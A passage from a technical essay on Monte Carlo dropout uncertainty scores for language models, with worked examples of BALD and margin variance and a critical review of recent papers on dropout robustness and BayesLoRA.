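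Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain the difference between predictive entropy and BALD with a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Predictive entropy is high because both classes are plausible. BALD is low if every pass gives the same even split, because learning the label would reveal little about the weights. Predictive entropy therefore reflects both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, while the average entropy of the passes reflects the aleatoric part and BALD reflects the epistemic part. This division assumes that the dropout masks are a reasonable substitute for the posterior.

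*Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) computes all three quantities for individual tokens, using 100 passes at a dropout rate of 0.1. It also confirms that BALD rises steadily with the dropout rate, so BALD values are comparable only when obtained at the same rate.

### A worked example

Suppose that four passes give these logits to answers A and B:

| Pass | Logit of A | Logit of B | Margin (A − B) | Probability of A |
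|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.881 |

The logits of A average 5.5, and their squared deviations sum to 5, so their variance is 5/3, or 1.67. The logits of B have a variance of 13/3, or 4.33, but the margin has a variance of only 2/3, or 0.67.

The average probability of A is 0.861, which gives a predictive entropy of 0.403 nats. The entropies of the four passes are 0.365, 0.582, 0.191 and 0.365, with an average of 0.376. BALD is the predictive entropy minus this average, or about 0.027 nats. Most of the uncertainty is therefore within the individual passes, and only about 7 percent comes from disagreement between them.

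We can compare the earlier coin and organist prompts by computing their margins from the invented probabilities. The margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

| Score | A or B | Coin | Organist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the margin | 0.67 | 0 | 7.10 |
| Variance of the probability | 0.0087 | 0 | 0.215 |
| Predictive entropy (nats) | 0.403 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy of the passes (nats) | 0.376 | 0.693 | 0.318 |
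| BALD (nats) | 0.027 | 0 | 0.375 |

Predictive entropy is the same for the coin and the organist and lower for the A-or-B question. The scores based on disagreement are by far the highest for the organist and lowest for the coin.

The order of averaging and softmax also matters. *UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026), which uses dropout in BERT-type text classifiers, averages the logits first and then applies softmax. In the example, this would give A a probability of 0.881 instead of 0.861. Either number can serve as a prediction, but BALD needs the average of the probabilities. With the entropy computed from the averaged logits, the subtraction becomes 0.365 − 0.376, which is negative and so can't measure disagreement.

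### Movement that changes nothing

The logit of B varied much more than the margin because the two logits tended to rise and fall together. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so this shared movement does not change the probabilities. Four passes with logits of (5,3), (9,7), (1,−1) and (5,3) would give each logit a variance of 10.7, yet A would have a probability of 0.881 in every pass. A user who looked only at the raw logit variance would wrongly conclude that the passes disagreed severely.

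The variance of a margin avoids this because it takes the shared movement into account:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

In the first example, the covariance is 2.67, and 1.67 + 4.33 − 5.33 gives the margin's 0.67. The one-layer formula also carries over to margins. If the only mask acts on the vector h that the output matrix multiplies, the variance of the margin is

p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ ((wⱼ(A) − wⱼ(B)) hⱼ)²

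where wⱼ(A) and wⱼ(B) are the weights that connect unit j to the two logits. A unit that pushes both logits up equally contributes nothing. In this special case, the user can calculate the variance exactly without any repeated passes.

When there are more than two candidate answers, one can centre each logit by subtracting the average over all candidates in the same pass. With two candidates, each centred logit is plus or minus half the margin, so both have a variance of 0.167 in the example. With K candidates, the centred variances add up to 1/K times the sum of the variances of all pairwise margins, so centring summarises every comparison. It is best to centre over the plausible answers only, because an average over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens mostly reflects tokens that the model would never produce.

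The alternative is to track one margin, usually between the leading answer and the runner-up. These two answers should be chosen from the average prediction and kept fixed across passes. If each pass instead subtracts its own second-highest logit from its own highest, the margin is always positive and a reversal looks like agreement. For the organist, the variance would fall from 7.10 to 0.25, even though "yes" has the higher logit in half of the passes and "no" in the other half.

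Shared movement in the logits may still carry some information. Xu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion*, detect unfamiliar inputs with an energy score, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Adding a constant to every logit lowers this score by that constant but leaves entropy and BALD unchanged. An unfamiliar input that lowers all the logits equally would therefore raise the energy without affecting the other two scores. This supports looking at the average level of the logits, but it does not justify treating their shared variance as uncertainty about which answer is right.

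### What softmax hides

Probabilities have the opposite problem, because softmax flattens out near 0 and 1. If there are two answers and A has probability a, a small change in the margin changes a by about a(1 − a) times as much. This factor is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.105 at a margin of 2, and 0.0003 at a margin of 8. If the four margins in the example were 8, 7, 9 and 8, their variance would still be 0.67, but the variance of the probability would fall from 0.0087 to about 0.0000001. BALD would fall from 0.027 to about 0.0001 nats.

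BALD and the variance of the probability are closely related. Smith and Gal show that this variance, up to a constant factor, is the leading term in a series expansion of BALD, which may explain why it often works well despite its improvised origins. They expand the logarithm around a probability of 1. Expanding around the average prediction instead gives a more accurate formula for two answers:

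BALD ≈ Var(probability) / (2a(1 − a)) ≈ ½ · a(1 − a) · Var(margin)

Both variances use the divisor T, to match the averages in BALD. In the example, the variance of the margin is then 0.5, and the last expression gives 0.026, close to the exact value of 0.027. BALD is therefore roughly the variance of the margin, weighted by how close the prediction is to a tie. Xu and colleagues find a term of the same form in the training loss. When logits vary at random, the average loss exceeds the loss at the average logits by about half the trace of the product of the loss curvature and the logit covariance. With two answers, this also reduces to ½ · a(1 − a) · Var(margin), so changes shared by both logits cancel out, and the term approaches zero as the prediction becomes certain.

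Whether this weighting is a defect depends on what the score is for. If the margin is 8 and varies by about 1, no plausible mask would change the answer, so a near-zero score is correct in that sense. But people who check language models care a great deal about confident mistakes. BALD cannot exceed the predictive entropy, because the average entropy of the passes cannot be negative. A confident average prediction therefore always gets a low score, as Smith and Gal point out. The variance of the margin can still differ between two confident answers, but the difference may only reflect the size of the activations, since dropout variance grows with it. Dividing the average margin by its standard deviation removes the effect of a uniform rescaling and measures how far the prediction is from a tie. This ratio is 2.4 in the original example and 9.8 in the confident one.

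A study that did not use dropout offers weak evidence for preferring logits when the variation comes from dropout masks. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) uses a language model's answers to set prior beliefs for a statistical classifier, which requires an estimate of how uncertain those answers are. With Gemma-2-27B, the variance of the log-odds across paraphrased prompts led to an average area under the curve of 0.714 on the classification tasks, compared with 0.661 for an entropy-based measure. The gap was widest on an income dataset, at 0.745 against 0.612. However, the gap may not be due to the logit scale alone, because the first score measures disagreement between prompts and the second measures the spread of the token probabilities.

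### How many passes a variance needs

A variance calculated from a few random masks is itself uncertain. If the logits or margins are roughly normally distributed across masks and the true variance is σ², then (T − 1) times the sample variance, divided by σ², follows a chi-squared distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. Such a distribution has a mean of T − 1 and a variance of 2(T − 1). The standard error of the sample variance, as a fraction of the true variance, is therefore

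√(2/(T − 1))

The last column below shows how often two questions would be ranked in the wrong order if one had twice the true variance of the other and each had its own random masks.

| Passes (T) | Relative standard error | Chance of wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 33% |
| 10 | 47% | 16% |
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 14% | below 0.1% |

With the four passes of the worked example, the relative error is 82 percent, so the margin's variance of 0.67 has a standard error of roughly 0.5. Halving the relative error takes about four times as many passes. The error is larger when a few masks produce extreme values. For a distribution with an excess kurtosis of 3, which means much heavier tails than a normal distribution, the relative error at 30 passes rises from 26 to 41 percent.

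BALD is also biased downward when T is small, because the average of a few passes lies closer to those passes than the average over all masks would. The measured disagreement is about (T − 1)/T of its true value, so three passes underestimate it by about a third and ten by about a tenth. This doesn't change the order of questions scored with the same number of passes, but it does affect comparisons with a fixed threshold. *Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) uses BALD to decide when a small model should stop learning from a larger one, and avoids the problem by comparing each score with a running quantile of earlier scores. The paper reports good results with three passes, although more passes made the method more stable. A filter like this can tolerate many individual errors if it is right on average, which is much easier than judging a single answer.

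Estimating the average prediction takes fewer passes than estimating the variance. In the example, the probability of A has a standard deviation of about 0.09 across masks, so its average over ten passes would have a standard error of about 0.03. Hossain and colleagues tried 3, 5 and 10 passes and saw diminishing returns in calibration after 5. Their result does not show how many passes a variance estimate needs, because calibration depends on the averaged prediction.

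### From one token to a whole answer

Most answers are longer than one token, and there are two ways to score them. One is to generate an answer once with dropout off, append it to the prompt and run the combined text through the model T times. Each pass computes logits at every position of the answer, and these are comparable across passes because the tokens before a given position are always the same. *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed text of this kind. Qwen3-4B solves a mathematics problem, and the finished solution is then run through the same model under a prompt that includes the correct answer. The paper compares several uncertainty scores, including BALD, at selected positions.

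The other way is to generate a separate answer on each pass and compare the texts. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, discuss a score of this type for machine translation, which measures the word overlap between the outputs of different passes. They object that it requires generating a separate text for every pass, and that longer answers probably look more diverse because they offer more chances for a mismatch. The comparison also mixes wording with content, since "born in 1620" and "his birth year was 1620" state the same fact but share few words. It can also miss disagreement entirely. In the worked example, if each pass always outputs its most probable token, all four passes answer A and the texts are identical.

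Scoring a fixed answer avoids these problems but examines only that answer. If the passes are split between two other answers, the fixed answer's score may barely reflect the disagreement. Malinin and Gales make the same criticism of earlier scores that considered only the single best translation. It seems sensible to use fixed text to judge whether to trust a particular answer, and free generation to find out what else the model might have said.

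### Adding up over tokens

For a fixed answer, the probability of the whole text in one pass is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Its logarithm is a sum:

log Pₜ(answer) = Σₗ log pₜ(token l | prompt and earlier tokens)

One simple score is the variance of this sum over the passes. Longer answers have more terms and tend to vary more, so users usually divide the sum by the number of tokens L first. Malinin and Gales normalise all their scores by length for this reason and found that it mattered in practice.

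Computing predictive entropy and BALD over all possible answers is infeasible, because a vocabulary of K tokens allows Kᴸ answers of length L. Malinin and Gales therefore approximate the entropy from sampled or high-probability answers, using two methods. The first takes the negative log probability of each answer under the averaged prediction and divides it by the answer's length. The second averages the entropy of the token distributions across positions. Both approach the same value with enough samples, but they can differ greatly for a single answer. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the answer contains the second. At that position, the first method gives −log 0.1, or 2.30 nats, while the second gives 0.33 nats whichever token the answer contains. The first method therefore reflects how surprising the particular answer is, and in Malinin and Gales's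 experiments it was better at finding errors in translations and transcriptions.

They apply the same position-by-position approach to BALD and average it along the answer. This is convenient because the T passes over a fixed text already contain everything it requires. However, it does not approach the true BALD score for whole answers even with unlimited samples. The exact score averages over answers written by each individual pass, while the approximation uses answers from the averaged model. To avoid this problem, Malinin and Gales introduce reverse mutual information, which swaps the roles of the two distributions:

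(1/T) Σₜ Σᵧ p̄(y) log( p̄(y) / pₜ(y) )

Here y can be a token or a whole answer. The outer average uses only answers from the averaged model, so a user can estimate the score correctly from answers already generated. In the single-token example the score is 0.029 nats, nearly the same as BALD. The two scores differ more when one pass assigns almost no probability to an answer that the others favour, because the logarithm then becomes very large.

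Averaging over tokens can also hide strong disagreement about a single token, and length normalisation cannot solve this. Take a 20-token answer in which the birth year has a BALD score of 0.40 and each of the other 19 tokens has a score of 0.01. The average is 0.03, the same as for an answer with mild disagreement about every word. The maximum over tokens would distinguish the two, though it is noisier and tends to increase with length. Malinin and Gales also note that scores near the start of an answer depend more on the input, and later ones more on the text already written. If the fixed answer gives a wrong year in its first sentence and repeats it in the third, the model can copy the year the second time, so the passes may agree on it completely.

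Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that in open-ended writing, passes can predict different valid continuations. BALD is then high even though the passes may not differ on any facts, so subtracting the average entropy does not fully remove the problem of multiple good answers.

### One mask for the sequence, or one for every token

Each pass can keep the same units switched off throughout the text or change them as it proceeds. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, considered this choice for recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and apply the same weights at every step. Earlier methods drew a new mask, or set of units to switch off, at each step. They did not apply dropout to the connections between steps, because researchers believed noise there would build up and drown the signal. Gal and Ghahramani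 instead draw one mask per sequence and also apply it to those connections.

Their argument is Bayesian. If a mask represents one draw of the weights, every token in a sequence must use the same mask, because a network's weights don't change between words. They add that the older view of dropout, as an average over many thinned networks, doesn't determine whether tokens should share a mask. The rule also applies to input words. Dropping "the" from "the dog and the cat" removes both instances, because both use the same row of the input matrix.

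They tested the method on a standard collection of about 890,000 words, using perplexity (the exponential of the average NLL per word; lower is better). The best earlier version of their large network had a perplexity of 78.4. The new method reduced it to 75.2 with a single ordinary pass, and to 73.4 when they averaged 1,000 stochastic passes. These results are good evidence that the method improves predictions, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the shared mask, because the new version also applied dropout in more places and used weight decay. They did not measure uncertainty and left that for later work.

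The choice affects how to combine the passes. Suppose that one pass gives both tokens of a two-token answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives both 0.1. Averaging the whole-answer probabilities, 0.81 and 0.01, gives 0.41. Averaging the passes at each token first gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Malinin and Gales note that only the first calculation is consistent with their definitions for whole answers, because it assumes that the same weights generate every token. Yet the second gave slightly better output in their tests with separately trained networks. On English-to-German translation it scored 30.1 against 29.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and on clean speech it got 4.2 percent of words wrong instead of 4.5. They suspect this is because their software selected the text one token at a time.

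Sharing a mask can also make the score much larger. Suppose a fixed answer has 20 tokens, and each token's log probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 across passes. If the tokens vary independently, the variance of their sum is 20 × 0.01, or 0.2. If a shared mask gives every pair of tokens a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 2.1, about ten times as large. In real language models, the variance falls somewhere in between even with separate masks, because later positions draw on the altered activations of earlier ones.

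Most current language models are transformers, which process all positions of a text in parallel, and a standard dropout layer draws a separate mask for each position. A transformer trained with dropout has therefore usually learned to cope with masks that change from token to token. Using one mask for the whole text matches the Bayesian idea of a single draw of the weights, but it creates a mismatch with training, which the derivation of MC dropout also gives reason to avoid. Separate masks match training, but then no single thinned network produces the answer. The choice matters even for one-token answers, because the masks also act on every token of the prompt. With separate masks, some of the noise probably averages out as the model combines information from different positions, so the same dropout rate can produce different amounts of variance under the two schemes.

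## Switching dropout on in models that were trained without it

A stochastic pass can apply its dropout mask at several places in a transformer, but many developers of large language models use no dropout during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. A user can still raise the dropout rate afterwards. The passes will then produce different outputs, but the differences come from a network that was never trained to work with units missing.

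### Where dropout can act

A transformer first represents each token as a vector called an embedding. A series of blocks then transforms these vectors, and each block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer gives each position information from other positions by averaging their vectors, using attention weights that add up to 1. The feed-forward layer works on each position separately, expanding its vector and shrinking it again. Residual connections add each layer's output to its input, so information can also bypass a layer.

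| Site | What a mask removes |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | Some entries of a token's vector before the first block |
| Attention weights | Links between positions, so that one token cannot draw on another |
| Feed-forward layers | Some units of the expanded vector |
| Residual connections | Some entries of a layer's output before the block adds it back |
| Adapters | Some numbers inside a LoRA adapter, while the frozen weights stay intact |

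Where dropout is applied affects what the variance measures. Suppose an attention layer averages one number over several positions, and the number is the same at each. By the one-layer formula, the variance at a dropout rate of 0.1 is 0.11 times the square of that number if all the attention is on one position, but only a tenth as large if the attention is spread evenly over ten. Attention dropout therefore produces more variance when a model relies on a single token. This happens even when the model has little epistemic uncertainty, such as when it copies a birth year from a document in the prompt.

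Users can also set a different rate at each site. Hossain and colleagues use 0.1 for embeddings, 0.2 for attention and 0.3 for feed-forward layers, to balance variability against stability. The factor p/(1 − p) is 0.11 for the embeddings and 0.43 for the feed-forward layers, so the noise variance for activations of the same size is nearly four times as large in the feed-forward layers. Two papers that both report MC dropout at a rate of 0.1 may have measured different things if one masked only the attention weights.

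### Why developers stopped using it in pretraining

Dropout rates in language models have fallen over time. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trace them from 0.5 in the first work on dropout to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5. The developers of the later LLaMA models do not report using any.

Developers train without dropout mainly because they now have so much text that they rarely need to repeat it. Dropout prevents overfitting, and a model overfits mostly by seeing the same examples again and again. In *One Epoch Is All You Need*, Komatsuzaki (2019) tested this with a transformer of 45 million parameters. One version made ten passes, or epochs, through 45 million tokens. Another made a single pass through 450 million tokens, which took the same number of training steps, and it matched the first version's best result in less than a third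 of those steps. Adding dropout at a rate of 0.1 made the single-epoch model worse, and higher rates hurt it more. When every example is new, doing well on the training data is practically the same as doing well on unseen data, so dropout only slows learning.

Liu and colleagues tested the same idea on larger models and more tasks. They pretrained BERT, which learns to fill in missing words, and Pythia, which predicts the next token, at 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The main comparisons were between models trained without dropout and models trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 for BERT or 0.3 for Pythia. Some Pythia models had "early dropout", which was on for the first 35 percent of training and then off, because earlier research had suggested that this might help.

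They measured the loss on held-out text for all the models. They also tested whether Pythia gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs that differed only slightly, and fine-tuned BERT on question answering and entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another). The models without dropout did best on every measure, although their advantage on entailment was marginal. Early dropout did worse than none. In a separate comparison on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs per rate, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3 but still made learning slower and less stable. These results give developers a good reason to omit dropout, at least for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters trained on data that do not repeat.

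Liu and colleagues also tried to replace facts stored in the BERT models with false ones. An editing method that changes the weights succeeded more often on models pretrained without dropout, while one that changes the activations worked about equally well on both kinds of model. They suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, so an editor has more to change. If so, a network pretrained without dropout has fewer spare copies, and a random mask is more likely to remove a stored fact entirely. Forced dropout could then produce high variance both on facts the network has learned well and on unknown ones. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and their explanation is less certain because the second editing method did not show the same difference.

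### What users can change

Recent open-weight models usually come with dropout off. The documentation for Hugging Face's Transformers library lists a default attention dropout of 0.0 for Qwen3 and hy_v3. Copies of configuration files on Hugging Face also give 0.0 for Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5. These values don't prove that the developers pretrained without dropout, because a developer can train with one setting and publish another. But they set the dropout rate that applies when a user loads the model and switches it to training mode.

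At a dropout rate of zero, every forward pass produces the same output, so the logit variance and BALD are zero for every question. A careless user could mistake this for certainty.

The user has to raise the dropout rate to get any disagreement between passes. If the code offers only attention dropout, masking other sites means adding new dropout layers. Returning only the dropout layers to training mode, as is usually advised, leaves attention dropout off in implementations that apply it inside the attention layer, without a separate dropout layer. The simplest check is to run the same prompt twice and see whether the logits change.

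Users of closed models have none of these options, because only the company that hosts the model can run it with dropout. Users send a prompt to the company's servers and receive text, sometimes with token probabilities. They can still sample several answers or rephrase the prompt.

### Variance without the training

Sengupta and colleagues switch dropout on to compute BALD for the models they distil. They put every dropout layer into training mode, set attention dropout to 0.1, and restore the original settings afterwards. The scores might have been constant in models trained with little or no dropout, so they checked two of their larger models on 500 texts, using three passes each.

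| Model | Mean BALD | Range | Mean change in top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.049 | 0.013–0.107 | 0.074 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.152 | 0.057–0.239 | 0.079 |

Every text had a BALD score above zero, and Sengupta and colleagues conclude that the signal is genuine. The positive scores do show that dropout had an effect, but almost any noise would produce them, because BALD is above zero whenever the passes give different probabilities. The check therefore cannot show that scores are higher where epistemic uncertainty is higher. It is also a weak test of models trained without dropout, because GPT-2 was trained with dropout at the same rate of 0.1.

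Models trained without dropout also lack the Bayesian justification, because Gal and Ghahramani's derivation requires training with it. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites this as a limit on using MC dropout with pretrained models that control robots.

There is also a practical problem, which is that rescaling keeps the average input to the next layer correct but not the average output if that layer is nonlinear. Suppose that a ReLU unit adds two products, 2 and −2. Without dropout, the sum is 0 and the unit outputs 0. At a dropout rate of 0.1, there is a 9 percent chance that only the positive product survives, in which case the unit outputs 2.22 after rescaling. In every other case the output is still 0. The average output is therefore 0.2, but the next layer was trained with an output of 0 for this input. Many such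 shifts, added up over dozens of layers, can produce activations unlike any that occurred in training. Training with dropout lets the later weights adjust to these shifts.

Forced dropout may still be a useful test of how fragile an answer is. If an answer stays the same when dropout removes a random tenth of the units, the network probably has several ways of reaching it, and such answers could well be right more often. But that link would be empirical, and someone would have to test it for each model and each set of dropout sites.

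### Nineteen small models

*Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (Caiado and Hahsler, 2026) reports the broadest test of how dropout affects transformer predictions. Caiado and Hahsler used 19 models with about 4 million to 355 million parameters, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. They fine-tuned each model on 800 true-or-false items and tested it on another 200, with 100 stochastic passes at each of five dropout settings.

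Many of these models had met dropout before. Since BERT and GPT-2 trained at a rate of 0.1, the baseline setting of 0.1 should be familiar to them. Even so, ten of the 19 models were more accurate with dropout off than at the baseline setting. These five lost the most:

| Model | Accuracy with dropout off | Accuracy at 0.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base-SQuAD2 | 0.735 | 0.497 | −0.238 |
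| ALBERT-base-v2 | 0.640 | 0.489 | −0.151 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.800 | 0.700 | −0.100 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.735 | 0.673 | −0.062 |
| SpanBERT-base | 0.745 | 0.701 | −0.044 |

Dropout at a modest rate made the first two models answer almost at random. Guessing would get half of the items right, so these models lost all their useful accuracy. The spread of their results is also consistent with guessing. If a model guessed independently on every item in every pass, its accuracy on 200 items would have a standard deviation of √(0.25/200), or 0.035. The measured values were 0.031 for the RoBERTa model and 0.034 for ALBERT.

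Caiado and Hahsler's abstract overstates the damage by calling it severe in 53 percent of the models, or ten of 19. The fifth-largest loss was 4.4 points, so the other five models that did worse with dropout lost no more than that. Accuracy fell by only about 1.4 points on average across all 19 models, so given the size of the five largest losses, the remaining 14 models must have gained about 2 points on average. Ten losses out of 19 is also close to what small effects in random directions would produce. The collapse of two or three models matters more than the count, because nobody would have predicted from the dropout rate alone which ones would fail.

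Caiado and Hahsler suspect that specialised models are fragile, because the model with the largest loss had earlier training on a question-answering dataset. They advise against using MC dropout with any model fine-tuned for a specific task. A handful of models is weak evidence for such broad advice, especially as the second-largest loss was in ALBERT, a general-purpose model. ALBERT's result is also questionable, because its accuracy varied between passes even with dropout supposedly off, when 100 identical passes should have given a standard deviation of zero. Some source of randomness must have remained on, perhaps a dropout layer that the settings did not turn off.

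Caiado and Hahsler computed accuracy separately for each pass and then averaged the 100 results, whereas MC dropout normally averages the probabilities first and scores the combined prediction. The two methods can give very different results. For example, if each pass has an independent 70 percent chance of answering any given question correctly, the accuracy per pass is 0.7, but the majority answer of 100 passes is almost always right. Their figures therefore show how much a single mask reduces accuracy and may overstate the harm to the averaged prediction. Averaging probably would not have restored the RoBERTa model's accuracy, though, because it helps only if the passes tend towards the right answers, and an accuracy of 0.497 is no evidence that they did.

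A user who wants only an uncertainty score can avoid the accuracy loss by taking the answer from an ordinary pass and using the stochastic passes to score its uncertainty. Caiado and Hahsler say in their abstract that the accuracy losses make MC dropout unsuitable for measuring uncertainty in the affected models, but they did not test whether disagreement between passes predicted errors. Their inference is plausible for the models that fell to chance. If the masked networks guess on nearly every question, they will disagree on nearly all of them, so the disagreement can't identify the hard ones. The score could still work well for a model that lost a few points of accuracy.

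Stable accuracy across passes isn't evidence of quality either. GPT-Neo-125M's accuracy had a standard deviation of zero at the baseline setting, which would happen whether the model answered every question correctly or answered "true" to all of them.

### Memory and reasoning

Caiado and Hahsler also claim that dropout damages memory much more than reasoning. They use SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, to measure memory, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, to measure reasoning. Half of their items came from each. The table gives the average accuracy of the 19 models.

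| Attention rate | Feed-forward rate | Memory | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.804 | 0.508 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.492 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.479 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.538 | 0.494 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.497 |

Memory accuracy falls by 27 points from the first row to the last, while reasoning accuracy falls by one point. The paper's conclusion gives losses of 8.7 and 2.3 points, which do not match this table. Caiado and Hahsler suggest that facts depend on precise activations, whereas reasoning relies on redundant pathways that still work under heavy dropout.

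The reasoning scores cannot support this explanation. With dropout off, the models averaged 0.508 on a task where guessing gets 0.5, so there was almost no accuracy to lose. Of the five best models at the baseline setting, only DeBERTa-v3-small was clearly better than chance at reasoning, scoring 0.669, while the other four scored between 0.462 and 0.535. A fair test would track DeBERTa-v3-small's reasoning score as the dropout rate rises, but for the higher rates the paper gives only the average over all models. If that score had fallen to 0.5, the average would have dropped by only 0.009.

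The memory items may not measure memory very well either. Caiado and Hahsler took each wrong answer from a different question, so a question about a date might have a person's name as the wrong answer. A model could often reject such an answer without knowing the right one. The table does show that heavy dropout destroys a skill the models had learned. This is hardly surprising, because at a rate of 0.6 the factor p/(1 − p) is 1.5, more than 13 times its value at 0.1.

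The paper recommends keeping dropout low for factual tasks, which is sensible advice for any task that a model does well. It also suggests that rates of 0.1 to 0.2 might improve calibration on reasoning tasks, but the experiments don't support this because they did not measure calibration. Caiado and Hahsler acknowledge that larger models might behave differently. Such models might have more redundancy and resist dropout better, but many were pretrained without dropout, which could make them more fragile.

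### Dropout confined to adapters

A model pretrained without dropout can still be trained with it during fine-tuning. Developers often go through a small fine-tuning dataset several times, which risks overfitting, so dropout becomes useful again. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their BERT models, including those pretrained without dropout, at dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.15. The models pretrained without dropout still did better than those pretrained with it, which suggests that a network can adapt to dropout masks late in its training.

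Adding dropout to a model trained without it takes little compute with LoRA adapters, because fine-tuning changes only the adapters, which often include dropout already. Doyle (2025), in *BayesLoRA*, proposes leaving that dropout on after fine-tuning and keeping the rest of the model deterministic. BayesFormer, an earlier design that Doyle describes, places dropout layers throughout a transformer, which Doyle considers impractical for large models that run without dropout in their core layers.

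For an input vector x, a layer with frozen weights W and an adapter made of two small matrices A and B computes, in BayesLoRA,

y = Wx + B · Dropout(Ax)

Matrix A reduces x from d numbers to r, the rank of the adapter. Dropout removes some of these r numbers, and B expands the rest back to full width. Doyle suggests that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks in several steps, could use the mean and variance of the passes to decide what to do. It would proceed if confidence is high and variance is low, ask a person if variance is high, and otherwise look for more information.

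This meets the most important condition of the Bayesian derivation, since the adapter has trained under the same kind of masks. But the derivation covers only the adapter. The frozen weights contribute no variance, so BayesLoRA cannot detect what the model failed to learn in pretraining, and Doyle acknowledges that any overconfidence in those weights remains. For example, if a model with an adapter for writing in a formal style never learned when the organist was born, its passes may agree on a wrong year, because the masks affect only what the adapter learned about style.

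### The variance formula

Doyle gives the variance of the adapter's output as

Var = p(1 − p) · ‖BAx‖²

where ‖BAx‖ is the length of the adapter's output vector. The one-layer formula gives a slightly different result. Write hₖ for the k-th of the r numbers in Ax, and bₖ for the column of B that multiplies it. With the usual rescaling, the variance summed over all the outputs is

p/(1 − p) · Σₖ ‖bₖ‖² hₖ²

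At Doyle's dropout rate of 0.15, the leading factor in the exact formula is 0.18 instead of 0.13. More importantly, the exact formula squares each term and then adds the squares, while Doyle's adds the terms first. The sums agree if the columns of B are orthogonal, but otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose that two terms contribute 3 and −3 to one output. The adapter then leaves that output unchanged, so Doyle's formula gives a variance of zero, but the exact variance is 0.18 × (9 + 9), or about 3.2.

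Doyle also proves that some inputs produce no variance. If Ax is zero, dropout has nothing to remove, so every pass gives the same output. Since A reduces d numbers to r, this happens in at least d − r independent directions. Doyle's test used adapters of rank 64 on a model with vectors of 768 numbers, which gives at least 704 such directions. Doyle acknowledges that an input can therefore be very unlike the fine-tuning data and still get an output of zero from the adapter. For a real sentence, the variance is exactly zero only if this happens in every layer with an adapter, so a variance that is too low but not zero is the more likely failure. The result also depends on applying dropout after A. Some implementations apply it to x before A, which can produce variance even when Ax is zero, because removing some entries of x can stop the rest from cancelling out.

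The formula does not support the paper's main theoretical claim that variance grows on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data. The variance is proportional to the square of the adapter's output, and an adapter responds most strongly in the directions that fine-tuning emphasised. Doyle argues that familiar inputs have bounded components in these directions, while an unfamiliar input could have large ones. However, a bounded component need not be small, and there is no general reason for unfamiliar inputs to point in those directions.

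An adapter might respond to a single direction and double the component along it. A familiar input of length 1 with a component of 0.8 in that direction then gives ‖BAx‖² = (2 × 0.8)² = 2.56. A random input of the same length in 768 dimensions has an average squared component of 1/768, so its average ‖BAx‖² is 4/768, or about 0.005. The familiar input therefore has roughly 500 times as much variance. Real unfamiliar text isn't a random vector, and later layers can increase or reduce the differences, but if anything the formula gives higher variance on familiar inputs.

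### Five sentences and a correlation

Doyle's experiments are more encouraging than the theory. They used DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, with adapters fine-tuned on a tenth of a collection of film-review sentences to classify each one as positive or negative. Doyle ran 20 passes on five sentences, the first two from the fine-tuning data. The last column below is a rough estimate of the variance of the logit margin, calculated by dividing the variance of the probability by (a(1 − a))², where a is the mean probability, to undo the flattening effect of softmax.

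| Sentence | Mean probability of "positive" | Variance of probability | Estimated variance of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| This movie was fantastic! | 0.979 | 0.00000 | below 0.012 |
| The plot was hard to follow. | 0.031 | 0.00000 | below 0.006 |
| I've seen better films | 0.839 | 0.00038 | 0.021 |
| The quarterly earnings exceeded expectations. | 0.215 | 0.00124 | 0.044 |
| florgle wumpus theory extrapolates | 0.231 | 0.00032 | 0.010 |

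Doyle concludes that the variance is near zero on familiar text and clearly higher on unfamiliar or ambiguous text. Part of this contrast comes from softmax, which shrinks the variance of the first two predictions because they are close to 1 and 0. The zero reported for the first sentence is rounded, so on the margin scale that sentence could have as much variance as the nonsense in the last row. The nonsense also has slightly less variance than the ambiguous review, although it is much further from anything in the fine-tuning data. With 20 passes, each variance has a relative standard error of about 32 percent, so that difference may be due to chance.

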